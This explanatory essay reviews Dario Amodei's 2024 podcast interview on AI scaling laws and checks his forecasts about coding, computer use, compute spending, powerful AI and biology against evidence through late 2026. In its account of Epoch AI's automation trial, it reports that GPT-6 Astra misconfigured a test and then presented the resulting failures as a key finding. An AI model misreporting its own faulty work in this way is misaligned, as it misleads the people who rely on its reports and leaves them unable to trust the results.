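# Dario Amodei on the Lex Fridman Podcast, episode 452 (November 2024)

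## The interview and its starting point, the scaling hypothesis

Dario Amodei is the chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. On 11 November 2024, the podcaster Lex Fridman released an interview with him as episode 452 of the Lex Fridman Podcast. The episode runs for more than five hours, and Amodei speaks for about the first two hours and forty minutes. Two colleagues follow him: Amanda Askell, a philosopher who works on Claude's character, and Chris Olah, who studies what goes on inside neural networks.

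Amodei studied physics and then biophysics before joining the Chinese company Baidu in late 2014. He later spent roughly five years at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, where he became vice president of research. He then left with several colleagues to found Anthropic.

In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. In October, Amodei published "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay on the good that AI could do, and Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules on safeguards. Shortly before the episode, Anthropic also released an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer by looking at screenshots and choosing where to click and what to type.

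The conversation assumes familiarity with several terms. A language model is a neural network with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run the model, and also the chips that supply it. In pre-training, the model learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Post-training shapes how the model behaves and reasons, largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people prefer or that pass a test. In 2024 pre-training still cost more than post-training, though Amodei could imagine that changing. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which developers score their models. Amodei relied most on SWE-bench, where a model must make a described change to a real codebase.

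### From speech recognition to a scaling law

Amodei's reasons for expecting far more capable AI go back to his work on speech recognition with Andrew Ng at Baidu, when he was a newcomer to AI. He remembers everyone saying that the field lacked the right algorithms. He gave the network more layers and more data and trained it for longer, and it kept getting better. He did not measure this precisely, and at first he assumed it was peculiar to speech. The early results of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, changed his mind in 2017. Language offered trillions of words to train on, and the models of the day needed no more than eight chips, so there was plenty of room to scale up.

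This led to the scaling hypothesis, the idea that models will keep getting more capable, up to human level and perhaps beyond, if model size, data and compute increase together. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei compares network size, training time and data to three reagents in a chemical reaction. If only one is increased, the reaction stops when the others run out.

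Amodei was also a co-author of the paper that put numbers on the idea. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks of between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and measured each one's loss on text it had not seen. Loss is an average penalty for bad prediction: the less probability a model gave to the token that actually came next, the higher the penalty. Where neither data nor compute held the model back, the loss L depended on the number of parameters N like this, with N_c a constant fitted to the results:

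L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Increasing the parameters tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, a fall of 16%. Doubling them lowers it by 5%. Halving the loss by adding parameters alone would take a network some nine thousand times larger. These gains are small for the increase in size, but the result was useful because they are steady. A laboratory could train small models, fit a line to their losses, and estimate how a much more expensive model would perform.

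The 2020 paper also found that larger networks need more data, though not in proportion. A network eight times larger needed only about five times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues revised this relationship in 2022 and gave data more weight. Their formula, which *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) sets out, adds up three sources of loss: a minimum that even an ideal model could not get below, because language is partly unpredictable; the error from having too few parameters; and the error from having too little data. Enlarging only the network does not reduce the error from having too little data.

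Nobody has a settled explanation of why the curve is so smooth. Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theory, and Amodei offered Fridman a guess that he called "pure speculation". It draws on the electrical noise in a resistor, whose strength falls off smoothly as one over its frequency. Amodei suspects that patterns in language become rarer in a similar way. A few are everywhere, such as the word "the" or the pairing of noun and verb. Grammatical agreement, sentence structure and the themes of paragraphs are less common, followed by a long tail of rarer ideas. On this view, a small network learns only the common patterns, and larger networks learn progressively rarer ones.

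Under this guess, if a pattern's frequency is proportional to one over its rank, the patterns ranked 100 to 1,000 together appear about as often as those ranked 1,000 to 10,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of patterns a network learns therefore brings a similar gain. If the frequencies of rarer patterns fell less smoothly, the gains would come in jumps and plateaus.

### Three claims with different support

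The hypothesis combines claims that need separate evidence. One of them, that prediction error falls predictably with scale, is well supported by measurements. Some of the 2020 trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and Amodei says that he and his colleagues later found the same pattern in images, video and mathematics. He still calls "scaling laws" a misnomer, because they are empirical regularities that could fail.

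Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower error brings useful ability. They warned that smooth improvement in loss could hide abrupt changes in what a model can do. Later evidence supports the link but shows that it is loose. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that falling loss has accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. But he also notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same pre-training loss and capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

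There is much less support for the claim that all this will continue to human level. Amodei's instinct is that there is no ceiling below that level, because humans can understand these patterns. This shows that some system can reach human level, but not that this way of training will get there. For that he relies on the track record. Critics said models would master syntax but never meaning, then sentences but never paragraphs, and each time they were wrong. He concedes that "nothing but inductive inference" supports the expectation that the next two years will resemble the last ten.

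The induction is weak because, by Amodei's own account, scale overcame some obstacles while others needed a workaround, and only the first kind are evidence that more scaling is enough. In an early 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he described his hypothesis as a list, written down in 2017, of about seven things that matter. The list includes the quality of the data and an objective "that can scale to the moon", and he counts reinforcement learning as one such objective. A hypothesis that broad easily accommodates the newer reasoning models, but it is also hard to say what would refute it.

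In the same interview the host, Dwarkesh Patel, paraphrased a deeper objection from the computer scientist Rich Sutton. The objection is that a system that learned as people do would not need billions of dollars of data and compute, plus purpose-built practice environments, to learn to use a spreadsheet. Amodei agreed that there is a real puzzle, since pre-training uses trillions of tokens and no human sees so many words. He guessed that it doesn't matter, because pre-training lies somewhere between human learning and human evolution, which gave people a head start that a network with random weights lacks. That may be right, but it only explains why pre-training needs so much data, not whether the method is sufficient.

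### What could stop it

Fridman asked what the cause would be if AI progress stopped before reaching human level. Amodei first named a shortage of data, which he thought possible but would bet against. The internet holds perhaps hundreds of trillions of words, many of them repetitive or written to rank well in search engines. But he said models can generate their own training data. AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, became better than any human at Go by playing against itself, without learning from human games. He thought reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and improve by reinforcement learning, were another version of this approach.

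The analogy is strongest where a program can check the result, as in Go, mathematics and much of coding. In early 2026, Amodei said his remaining doubt was about tasks that a program can't check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel, though he said that skills were already carrying over to them from checkable work.

Evidence also suggests that better data can substitute for more data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired the public training recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public text collections of each year. Newer data made training 12 times more efficient, while newer model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, millions of times fewer than the biggest commercial runs, so the ratio may not hold at that scale.

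The next possible limit Amodei considered was compute. He expected companies to build clusters of chips costing a hundred billion dollars, and if even those fell short, they would need either more scale or a more efficient method. He also allowed that models might "just stop getting better" for reasons nobody understands, in which case the fix might be a new architecture or optimisation method. He had seen apparent plateaus before that turned out to be numerical instability and went away once researchers found the fault.

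### The slowdown reports and the later evidence

The press was reporting a stop of roughly this kind that week. The Information reported on 9 November 2024 that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was improving on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on its predecessor. Reuters and Bloomberg published similar accounts within days, and Bloomberg's also covered Google and Anthropic.

Two years later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released the company's record of pre-training loss back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, hoping that rival developers would adopt the measure for shared safety standards. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) observes that the record shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, models almost three years apart. The reporters were therefore right that pre-training had nearly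 stalled at OpenAI.

Capability had not slowed. The research group Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of four measures at around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was a coding index that allows five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not targeted in recent reinforcement learning. On Epoch AI's combined index of many benchmarks, the best model scored 147 in April 2025 (o3) and 155 that December (GPT-5.2 Pro). In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread of notes still running in 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist adds that each company sped up separately. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025.

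This is a qualified success for Amodei's argument. He had correctly named reasoning models as a way around the data limit, but OpenAI's progress between 2023 and 2025 did not come from simply training bigger networks on more text. He now says that reinforcement learning follows the same kind of law, with scores rising with the logarithm of training time. Patel's objection that nobody has published such a law across many orders of magnitude still has force.

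Pre-training progress then sped up again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's record of 13 models. The record tracks loss (log-perplexity) on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Under a power law with diminishing returns, the decline should have slowed unless spending or efficiency had jumped.

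The cause is disputed. One explanation is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), suggests instead in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pre-training, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied a backlog of ordinary research and idle computing capacity all at once. That fits the dates well and would make the steep stretch a one-off. Mowshowitz also raises doubts about the measurement, citing a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens and the small test sample, but thinks it unlikely that the whole shape is an artefact.

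Oddly, the general capability indexes also show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models differ in how well they use several output tokens. The researchers said this hypothesis was less thoroughly reviewed than their usual work.

Anthropic's figures came out the day before, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan, who was lead author on the 2020 paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published a loss curve that also falls over time. He calls loss an excellent tool for forecasting a model's strength after pre-training, but warns that it misses whatever reinforcement learning adds. However one interprets the 2026 kink, both companies' curves make it hard to argue that pre-training has stopped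 yielding gains. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, drew the same conclusion from OpenAI's alone.

### The near-term predictions

Amodei also made forecasts with timelines. The best known concerns SWE-bench, where he said models had gone from 3 or 4% at the start of 2024 to about 50% in October and would "probably" reach 90% in another year. Later in the conversation he shortened the estimate to ten months.

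The starting comparison makes the trend look slightly steeper than it was, because the early scores come from the full benchmark, while the 49% that Anthropic announced for its updated Sonnet comes from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers had screened for fairness. On that subset, Anthropic reported 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in late November, so the forecast was wrong by either deadline. Claude Mythos Preview reached 93.9% in April 2026, about five months late.

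Amodei had said that a score near 100% would mean a real gain in programming ability if nobody had over-trained for the test. There is some doubt about whether that condition was met. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026, after an audit of problems its models often failed. The audit found faulty tests in more than half of those problems, and signs that leading models had seen some of the solutions in training. Working programmers did notice a change, though. Simon Willison, who writes a widely read weblog on software, says coding agents became markedly more useful in November 2025, almost exactly when the prediction was due.

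Amodei's prediction about computer use was less accurate. Models then completed 14 to 22% of the tasks on OSWorld, a standard test made up of chores in ordinary desktop programs. He guessed that a year later they would do such tasks "very, very reliably", and he had put human-level reliability at 80 or 90%. Anthropic's best result in November 2025 was 66.3%, on a corrected version of the test. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 75% in March 2026, above the 72% that people scored in the original study. Models therefore passed the measured human level about four months after the year was up, but that level was lower than the one he had in mind.

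His spending forecasts were more accurate. He put the leading companies' clusters at around $1 billion each in 2024, and expected a few billion in 2025, more than ten billion in 2026, and ambitions to build hundred-billion-dollar clusters by 2027. Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI was running in early 2025, held roughly $7 billion of hardware. Ambitions on the hundred-billion-dollar scale came early, in January 2025, when OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years, although across several sites. The Financial Times reported an order of about $40 billion in chips for the first site, in Abilene, Texas.

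Training runs have not grown as much as the clusters. Sam McCandlish, the 2020 paper's other lead author and now Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had each taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, often far fewer. The remark, which the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), covers models that advanced the frontier. A hundred thousand Nvidia H100 chips, the standard of 2024, would perform 10^26 operations in about a month at 40% of their rated speed. Much of the new hardware presumably goes to serving customers and running experiments. Amodei had allowed for efficiency as a fallback in case a hundred-billion-dollar cluster proved too small, but it seems to have contributed much of the progress well before that point.

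In his last forecast, Amodei expected AI to take over most of the work of writing code, possibly by 2026 or 2027, because a model can run what it writes and learn from the result. He did not expect programmers to disappear, arguing that when AI does 80% of a job, people spend their working day on the rest. Programmers would move to system design and to judging whether a product is any good. He expected this arrangement to last two to four years and said that it would end some day.

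The part about code has come true at Anthropic. In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of lines of code within three to six months, and in early 2026 he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that this had happened at Anthropic and at some of its customers. According to a securities filing of October 2026, Claude accounted for over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, had objected that compilers also write all the lines of software, so a count of lines is not the same as a gain in productivity. Amodei agreed and called his measure "a very weak criterion". He said that doing 90% of an engineer's whole job would be a much stronger one, and a 90% drop in demand for engineers stronger still. Patel replied that he could not yet see a flood of new software in the wider world.

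The evidence on jobs is more limited. Economists at Stanford found in August 2025 that employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 had dropped by nearly a fifth from its peak in late 2022, while employment of older developers had not fallen. How much of the drop is due to AI is still disputed. The longest version of Amodei's forecast runs until late 2028.

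## When powerful AI arrives and how fast it changes the world

Amodei's forecasts about coding and computer use were steps towards a bigger one, about when AI will overtake human experts in general. He calls such a system "powerful AI". Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, defines it by a list of properties, most of which Fridman read aloud in the interview:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
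- It has everything a person working remotely has, including audio, video, a mouse and keyboard and internet access, and it uses them with more skill than the most capable humans.
- It can work alone for hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary.
- It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
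- The copies can work on separate tasks or collaborate on one.

His shorthand for all this is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Amodei dislikes the usual term, AGI (artificial general intelligence), because people talk about it as a point that AI will one day cross. He compared this to people in 1995 saying that "once we have supercomputers" they would sequence the genome. Computers got faster and people sequenced the genome, but there was no particular day when ordinary computers became supercomputers.

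Events in 2026 support Amodei's view of the term "AGI". When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the AI engineering newsletter Latent Space reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, "says AGI is here". In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a new record on Epoch AI's capabilities index, but the business professor Ethan Mollick called it only "almost" AGI. Amodei still needs a threshold, because his essay forecasts what will happen in the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, and somebody has to decide when those years begin. His list helps because each item can be checked separately.

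### The forecast and its caveats

Asked when powerful AI would arrive, Amodei first predicted that people would leave out his caveats and repeat for two years that an AI chief executive had said 2026 or 2027.

Amodei based his estimate on the recent pace of progress. He said models were at about the level of a high-school student in 2022 and an undergraduate in 2023, and were starting to reach PhD level in 2024. Developers were also adding missing abilities, such as computer use and image generation. If that trend continued, powerful AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027.

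Amodei called his extrapolation "totally unscientific" and said he did not fully believe it. Data could run out, clusters might not grow as planned, or a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips. He thought a mild delay was most likely, so his central estimate was a little later than the dates he became known for. He also said it was still possible that powerful AI wouldn't arrive for a hundred years, though this was quickly becoming less likely as the obstacles cleared.

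The caveats were needed because school levels are a much weaker basis for a forecast than the scaling laws. Nobody has measured the distance from undergraduate to PhD, or from PhD to Nobel Prize, and there is no reason to think models will cover each in a year. A model can also answer a doctoral student's exam questions without being able to do the student's research.

The Lex Fridman Podcast was itself the first to shorten the answer, in the clip that opened the episode. The clip included the hundred-year remark and Amodei's concession that one could "quibble" about which tasks the levels refer to. It left out "totally unscientific", the list of things that could go wrong, his doubts about the straight line, and the mild delay. It then cut straight to a comment about deploying millions of copies, which he had made about 15 minutes earlier in the conversation. Anyone who heard only the clip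 would take 2026 or 2027 as his best guess.

Amodei has kept to roughly the same dates since. In his January 2026 essay on AI's dangers, "The Adolescence of Technology", he wrote that powerful AI could be one or two years away but might take considerably longer. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found this entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February, Amodei put the chance of powerful AI within ten years at 90%. He attributed about half of the remaining 10% to upheavals, such as an invasion of Taiwan, and the other half to his doubt about tasks that a program can't check, such as making a discovery like CRISPR, the gene-editing technique. He also said the models had progressed from high school level to college level to "beginning to do PhD and professional stuff", and were further ahead in code. He had placed them at about the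 same level fifteen months earlier, and at a rate of one level a year they should have moved well past it by then. It was a passing remark, but it suggests that the higher levels take longer to reach.

### How the forecast stands in December 2026

AI has come closest to Nobel level in mathematics, where it has passed one of the essay's own tests, proving unsolved theorems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and has helped solve long-open problems. An OpenAI system also proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics and is one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize. The written proof is 1,147 pages long. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed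 the computer-checked version. In theoretical physics, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) credits Anthropic's model with solving two open problems.

However, the definition requires this in most relevant fields, where the evidence is much weaker. In *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), the best model scored 12% on tasks from eleven fields, including biology, law and chip design. The benchmark was meant to be hard, which partly explains the low score.

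Epoch AI's trial is more telling because it used an ordinary standard, whether the group would accept the work from its own staff. Six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in October, in *We tried to automate Epoch*, that the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. All of the work would have needed revision or rejection. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

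A month later, Hong (2026) tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and again none of the six met the standard. Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings. Those are serious faults if AI is to work at the level of a Nobel Prize winner. But the group had already dropped a basic charting task from the trial, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try and Epoch AI now partly automates that work.

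The results for long independent work are similarly mixed. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, such as architecture, animation and data analysis, to a standard that a paying client would accept. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the test came out, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, met it on 15.8%. AI is much further along in software. The writers at Latent Space described GPT-6 Astra as a fully capable AI engineer after using more than 20 billion tokens of it.

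Current models have the tools to work remotely, but not yet the skill the definition requires. In OpenAI's tests of computer use, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, taking about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

Amodei's prediction about the number of copies looks likely to hold. He said in 2024 that companies were running thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of instances of a model, and that clusters would have room for millions within two to three years. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts the upper bound on the number of AI agents that could soon exist at nearly 2 billion, if they run on cheap models. Even a hundredth of that would be nearly 20 million, although cheap models don't have genius-level ability.

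Powerful AI, as Amodei defined it, had not arrived by early December 2026. But his forecast has not failed, since 2027 is still to come and he expected some delay. AI still falls short mainly in breadth and reliability, and the jump from 65% to 82% in Epoch AI's trial shows that these can improve quickly.

### Why not in days, and why not in a century

Amodei told Fridman that he wrote "Machines of Loving Grace" because people who hear only about risks think only about risks. He wanted to describe what people would gain by getting past the dangers. He expected to be wrong about all the details. The essay's main question is how quickly the world would change once powerful AI existed, and he argues against two opposite answers.

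Amodei disagreed with the view that powerful AI will change everything within days, arguing that intelligence is only one ingredient of progress. In that view, which he admitted he was caricaturing, AI builds better AI, which builds better AI still, and solving the resulting equation shows every possible technology being invented by the end of the week. But an air force with plenty of pilots and no spare planes gains little from more pilots, and a civilisation with plenty of intelligence will similarly run short of something else. New chips take a long time to produce, and cells grow at their own speed.

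Complex systems are another limit, because more intelligence improves predictions of them only a little. For example, if small errors in a forecast doubled every month, predicting one month further ahead would require measurements twice as precise, and a thousandfold improvement in precision would add only ten months. Amodei guessed that an AI "a zillion times smarter" than people might predict the economy a year ahead instead of a quarter. In biology, he thinks running the experiment will often work better than any model of it.

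Amodei also sees people as an obstacle to rapid change. He said it had been hard to get them to adopt even technologies with very strong evidence behind them, and hard to get simple things past regulators. An AI that made itself dictator could bypass some of this, though he thinks even that AI would have trouble with the complexity, and he doesn't want one. AI that leaves humans in charge has to follow human laws, and he thinks its introduction needs democratic legitimacy, which it would lack if a small group of developers decided what is best for everyone.

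Amodei attributed the opposite answer to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had responded to the essay. In Amodei's paraphrase, Cowen expects radical change, but over 50 or 100 years. Amodei had more sympathy for this position. Computers and the internet raised productivity less than people had hoped, and many poor countries still lack older technologies.

His counterargument comes from watching customers and governments. In most large organisations, he finds a few people who see where AI is going but can't move the institution alone. When a competitor adopts AI, those people can point to the danger of falling behind, as when a bank worries about a hedge fund or the United States about China. He says barriers that looked permanent then give way "gradually and then all at once". He therefore expects the change to take five or ten years, but calls this "just an instinct" and says he can easily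 see how he might be wrong.

The mechanism is plausible for companies but less so for a drug regulator, which has no competitors, and drug approval is one of the slowest steps in the future Amodei describes.

In February 2026 he cited Anthropic's own sales as evidence. Revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from nothing to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025, and he guessed that growth would slow somewhat in 2026. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, still twelve times that of a year earlier, according to the company's November filing, though quarter-to-quarter growth had slowed. These sales are strong evidence of adoption but weaker evidence against Cowen, since companies also bought many computers before the benefits showed up in productivity statistics.

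Dwarkesh Patel suspects that slow adoption is an excuse for models that aren't good enough. An AI can read a company's entire files in minutes, and a buyer can copy one that has already proved itself, so it should be easier to take on than a human employee. Yet the world spends some $50 trillion a year on wages. Amodei answered that large companies adopt even Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which is easy to install, months later than start-ups do, because lawyers and security staff have to approve it first. Both explanations are probably true. Hong and colleagues' finding that a 65% score still means rejected work supports Patel, but it also implies that adoption could speed up sharply once models score high enough for their work to be accepted.

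### A century of biology in five to ten years

Amodei makes his most detailed case about biology, the field he trained in. He predicts that powerful AI would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". That progress could prevent or treat nearly all infectious diseases, cut cancer deaths by 95% or more, and extend the human lifespan to about 150 years.

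Amodei thinks biologists' biggest problem is that they can see little of what happens inside a living body and change even less. A few inventions, such as the microscope, gene sequencing and CRISPR, have let them see or change more. In the essay, he estimates that about one such discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. If a million AI systems could make these discoveries ten times as fast, he argues, advances in the rest of medicine would follow.

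Amodei has three reasons for thinking that talent limits the rate of major discoveries. First, the same few researchers make them repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Second, many could have been made sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Third, successful projects were often small and poorly funded. The first reason is the weakest, since a scientist with one famous discovery also gets better students and more money for the next. Amodei stops short of predicting a hundredfold speed-up because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments take time.

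Amodei told Fridman that AI would at first work like a graduate student. A professor would set a project, and the AI would read the literature, order equipment, analyse the results and choose the next experiment, hiring a human assistant for physical work. A professor who once had 50 students would have 1,000. Later the roles would reverse, and AI would run the laboratory. The early stage has begun on a modest scale. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as often as specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Biologists use the language models for tasks including literature reviews, writing and coding.

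Clinical trials are the hardest part to speed up. Amodei hopes that a trial that now needs 5,000 people and a year to enrol them might need 500 people and two months. Better statistical design would help, but most of the reduction would have to come from better drugs. The number of patients needed to detect an effect falls with the square of the effect's size, so a trial with a tenth as many patients requires an effect about 3.2 times as large. The essay argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The Covid vaccines worked very well and were approved in nine months. However, a side effect that strikes one patient in a thousand would probably show up in a trial of 5,000 people but probably not in a trial of 500.

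Amodei suggested that everything due to happen by 2100 might happen between 2027 and 2032, about fifteen times faster. Clinical trials could keep new drugs from reaching patients that quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that a drug takes twelve years to develop, seven of them in trials that AI cannot shorten. Even if AI eliminated the other five years, development would be only 1.7 times faster, and a drug conceived in 2027 would reach patients in 2034. AI could still develop many more drugs at once, so by 2032 there might be decades' worth of new medicines in development, but few patients would be taking them.

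Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. In September 2026 the company announced that the first patient had received a dose in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. The AI that found rentosertib was far less capable than the kind Amodei describes, but a better one would not by itself shorten this trial.

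### AI that builds AI

Amodei's doubts about very fast change seem less well founded for AI research itself. In 2024 he said that people who expected AI to build ever better AI within days didn't understand how slowly human systems move. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He gave this as one of his reasons for calling on the industry to slow down.

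In an estimate published the same month, Anthropic found that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The ratings came from Anthropic's own models, so the exact figure deserves some caution. The effect on speed is also uncertain. If that 26% took no time and nothing else changed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. But the researchers doing the other 74% also use AI, and Claude's share was rising steeply.

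This doesn't refute what he told Fridman, because he had said that hardware and biology lack programming's quick feedback. AI could therefore improve very quickly while medical researchers still waited for cells to grow and patients to enrol. In the 2026 essay he still thought AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he now counted those years from the time of writing.

### Meaning and power

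Near the end of the interview, Fridman asked where people would find meaning if AI did most of the work. Amodei imagined someone who spends 60 years in a job and then learns that it was all a simulation. That person would still have made moral choices, made sacrifices and gained skills. Likewise, a physicist who discovered relativity would lose little by learning that an alien had discovered it 20,000 years earlier. Amodei thinks meaning comes from the process and from how people treat each other along the way.

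Both examples have a weakness, because the person only finds out afterwards. A young scientist in a world of powerful AI would know from the start that a machine could do the work better, and might never begin. Amodei accepted that a badly designed society could leave people without any long-term source of meaning. He also pointed out that much of the world is still struggling to get by, and that treating meaning as the only important thing is partly a habit of the economically fortunate.

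Amodei was optimistic about meaning but much less so about the economy and power. He wanted the benefits to reach everyone, but said that when things have gone wrong for humans, it was often because humans mistreated other humans. He worried most about "the concentration of power, the abuse of power", perhaps even more than about AI acting on its own. He had dictatorships in mind, where a few people exploit a great many. His definition of powerful AI illustrates the danger, because whoever controlled the data centre would command millions of expert workers without needing anyone else's cooperation.

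## The race to the top and the Responsible Scaling Policy

Amodei fears what a few people could do with powerful AI, yet he runs a company that is trying to build it. He justifies this with a theory he calls the race to the top, in which companies compete to adopt good practices. The alternative is a race to the bottom, in which companies cut corners on safety to keep up with each other, and everyone loses whichever company wins. He told Fridman that "the point isn't to be virtuous" but to move the whole industry to a better equilibrium.

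The argument has four premises. First, a leading company can adopt a safer practice before its rivals do and remain competitive. Second, recruits, customers and the public reward it. Third, rivals then copy the practice. Fourth, the benefit of this copying outweighs the harm of adding another strong competitor.

Amodei's main example is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. One of Anthropic's early teams, led by Chris Olah, worked on it, although the work had no commercial use for three or four years. The research attracted recruits, and Amodei asked them to tell the companies they had turned down why they chose Anthropic. Soon other companies had interpretability teams too. Anthropic lost a hiring advantage, but Amodei was pleased because the company then had to find a new way to be ahead.

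Amodei described published rules for how models should behave as another case of the race to the top. In December 2022 Anthropic described constitutional AI, a training method in which a model judges its own answers against a written list of principles. OpenAI later released its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, with worked examples. Amodei offered no evidence that OpenAI was copying Anthropic. He also said Anthropic could learn from the parts of the Model Spec that its own method lacked.

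The theory also explains why he left OpenAI. He said he disagreed with the company about how to build and sell models cautiously and honestly, and how to make safety more than "something we say because it helps with recruiting". He denied leaving over the deal with Microsoft or over selling models at all, since he had helped to build and commercialise GPT-3. He thinks it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust, run a "clean experiment", and let others copy it if it works. His complaint about recruiting is in some tension with his theory, which itself depends heavily on recruiting. He answers that researchers are sophisticated enough to tell substance from appearance.

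### How well the premises hold up

A leading company can afford practices such as running an interpretability team or publishing a document, which cost little compared with a training run. Measures that would delay a model or keep it off the market are a harder test of the race to the top.

The evidence that recruits reward good practice is mostly Amodei's own experience. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited came because of some responsible practice. Once a few of them had told other companies this, those companies became much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". Amodei is well placed to see this, but he also has a strong interest in believing it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the mechanism but points out that people who want a job at Anthropic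 have a reason to praise whatever Anthropic is proud of, so rivals may overestimate how much recruits care. Amodei claims only that something similar sometimes happens with customers and the media.

There is better evidence that other companies copied Anthropic. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within a few months, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts eleven other companies that have done so. Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit, because most of the eleven published their policies after a May 2024 summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies promised governments that they would do so.

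The whole argument depends on the premise that the gain outweighs the harm, and that premise has the least support. Amodei conceded in November 2026 that there is "a real tension". A company in the lead can pull others upwards with more force, he said, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic races to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so encourages its rivals to do both. If, as he believes, even the best current practices are far too weak for superintelligence, the result is a faster race with inadequate safeguards. He also points out that Amodei admits a company can still pull others upwards from second place, which weakens the case for trying to be first.

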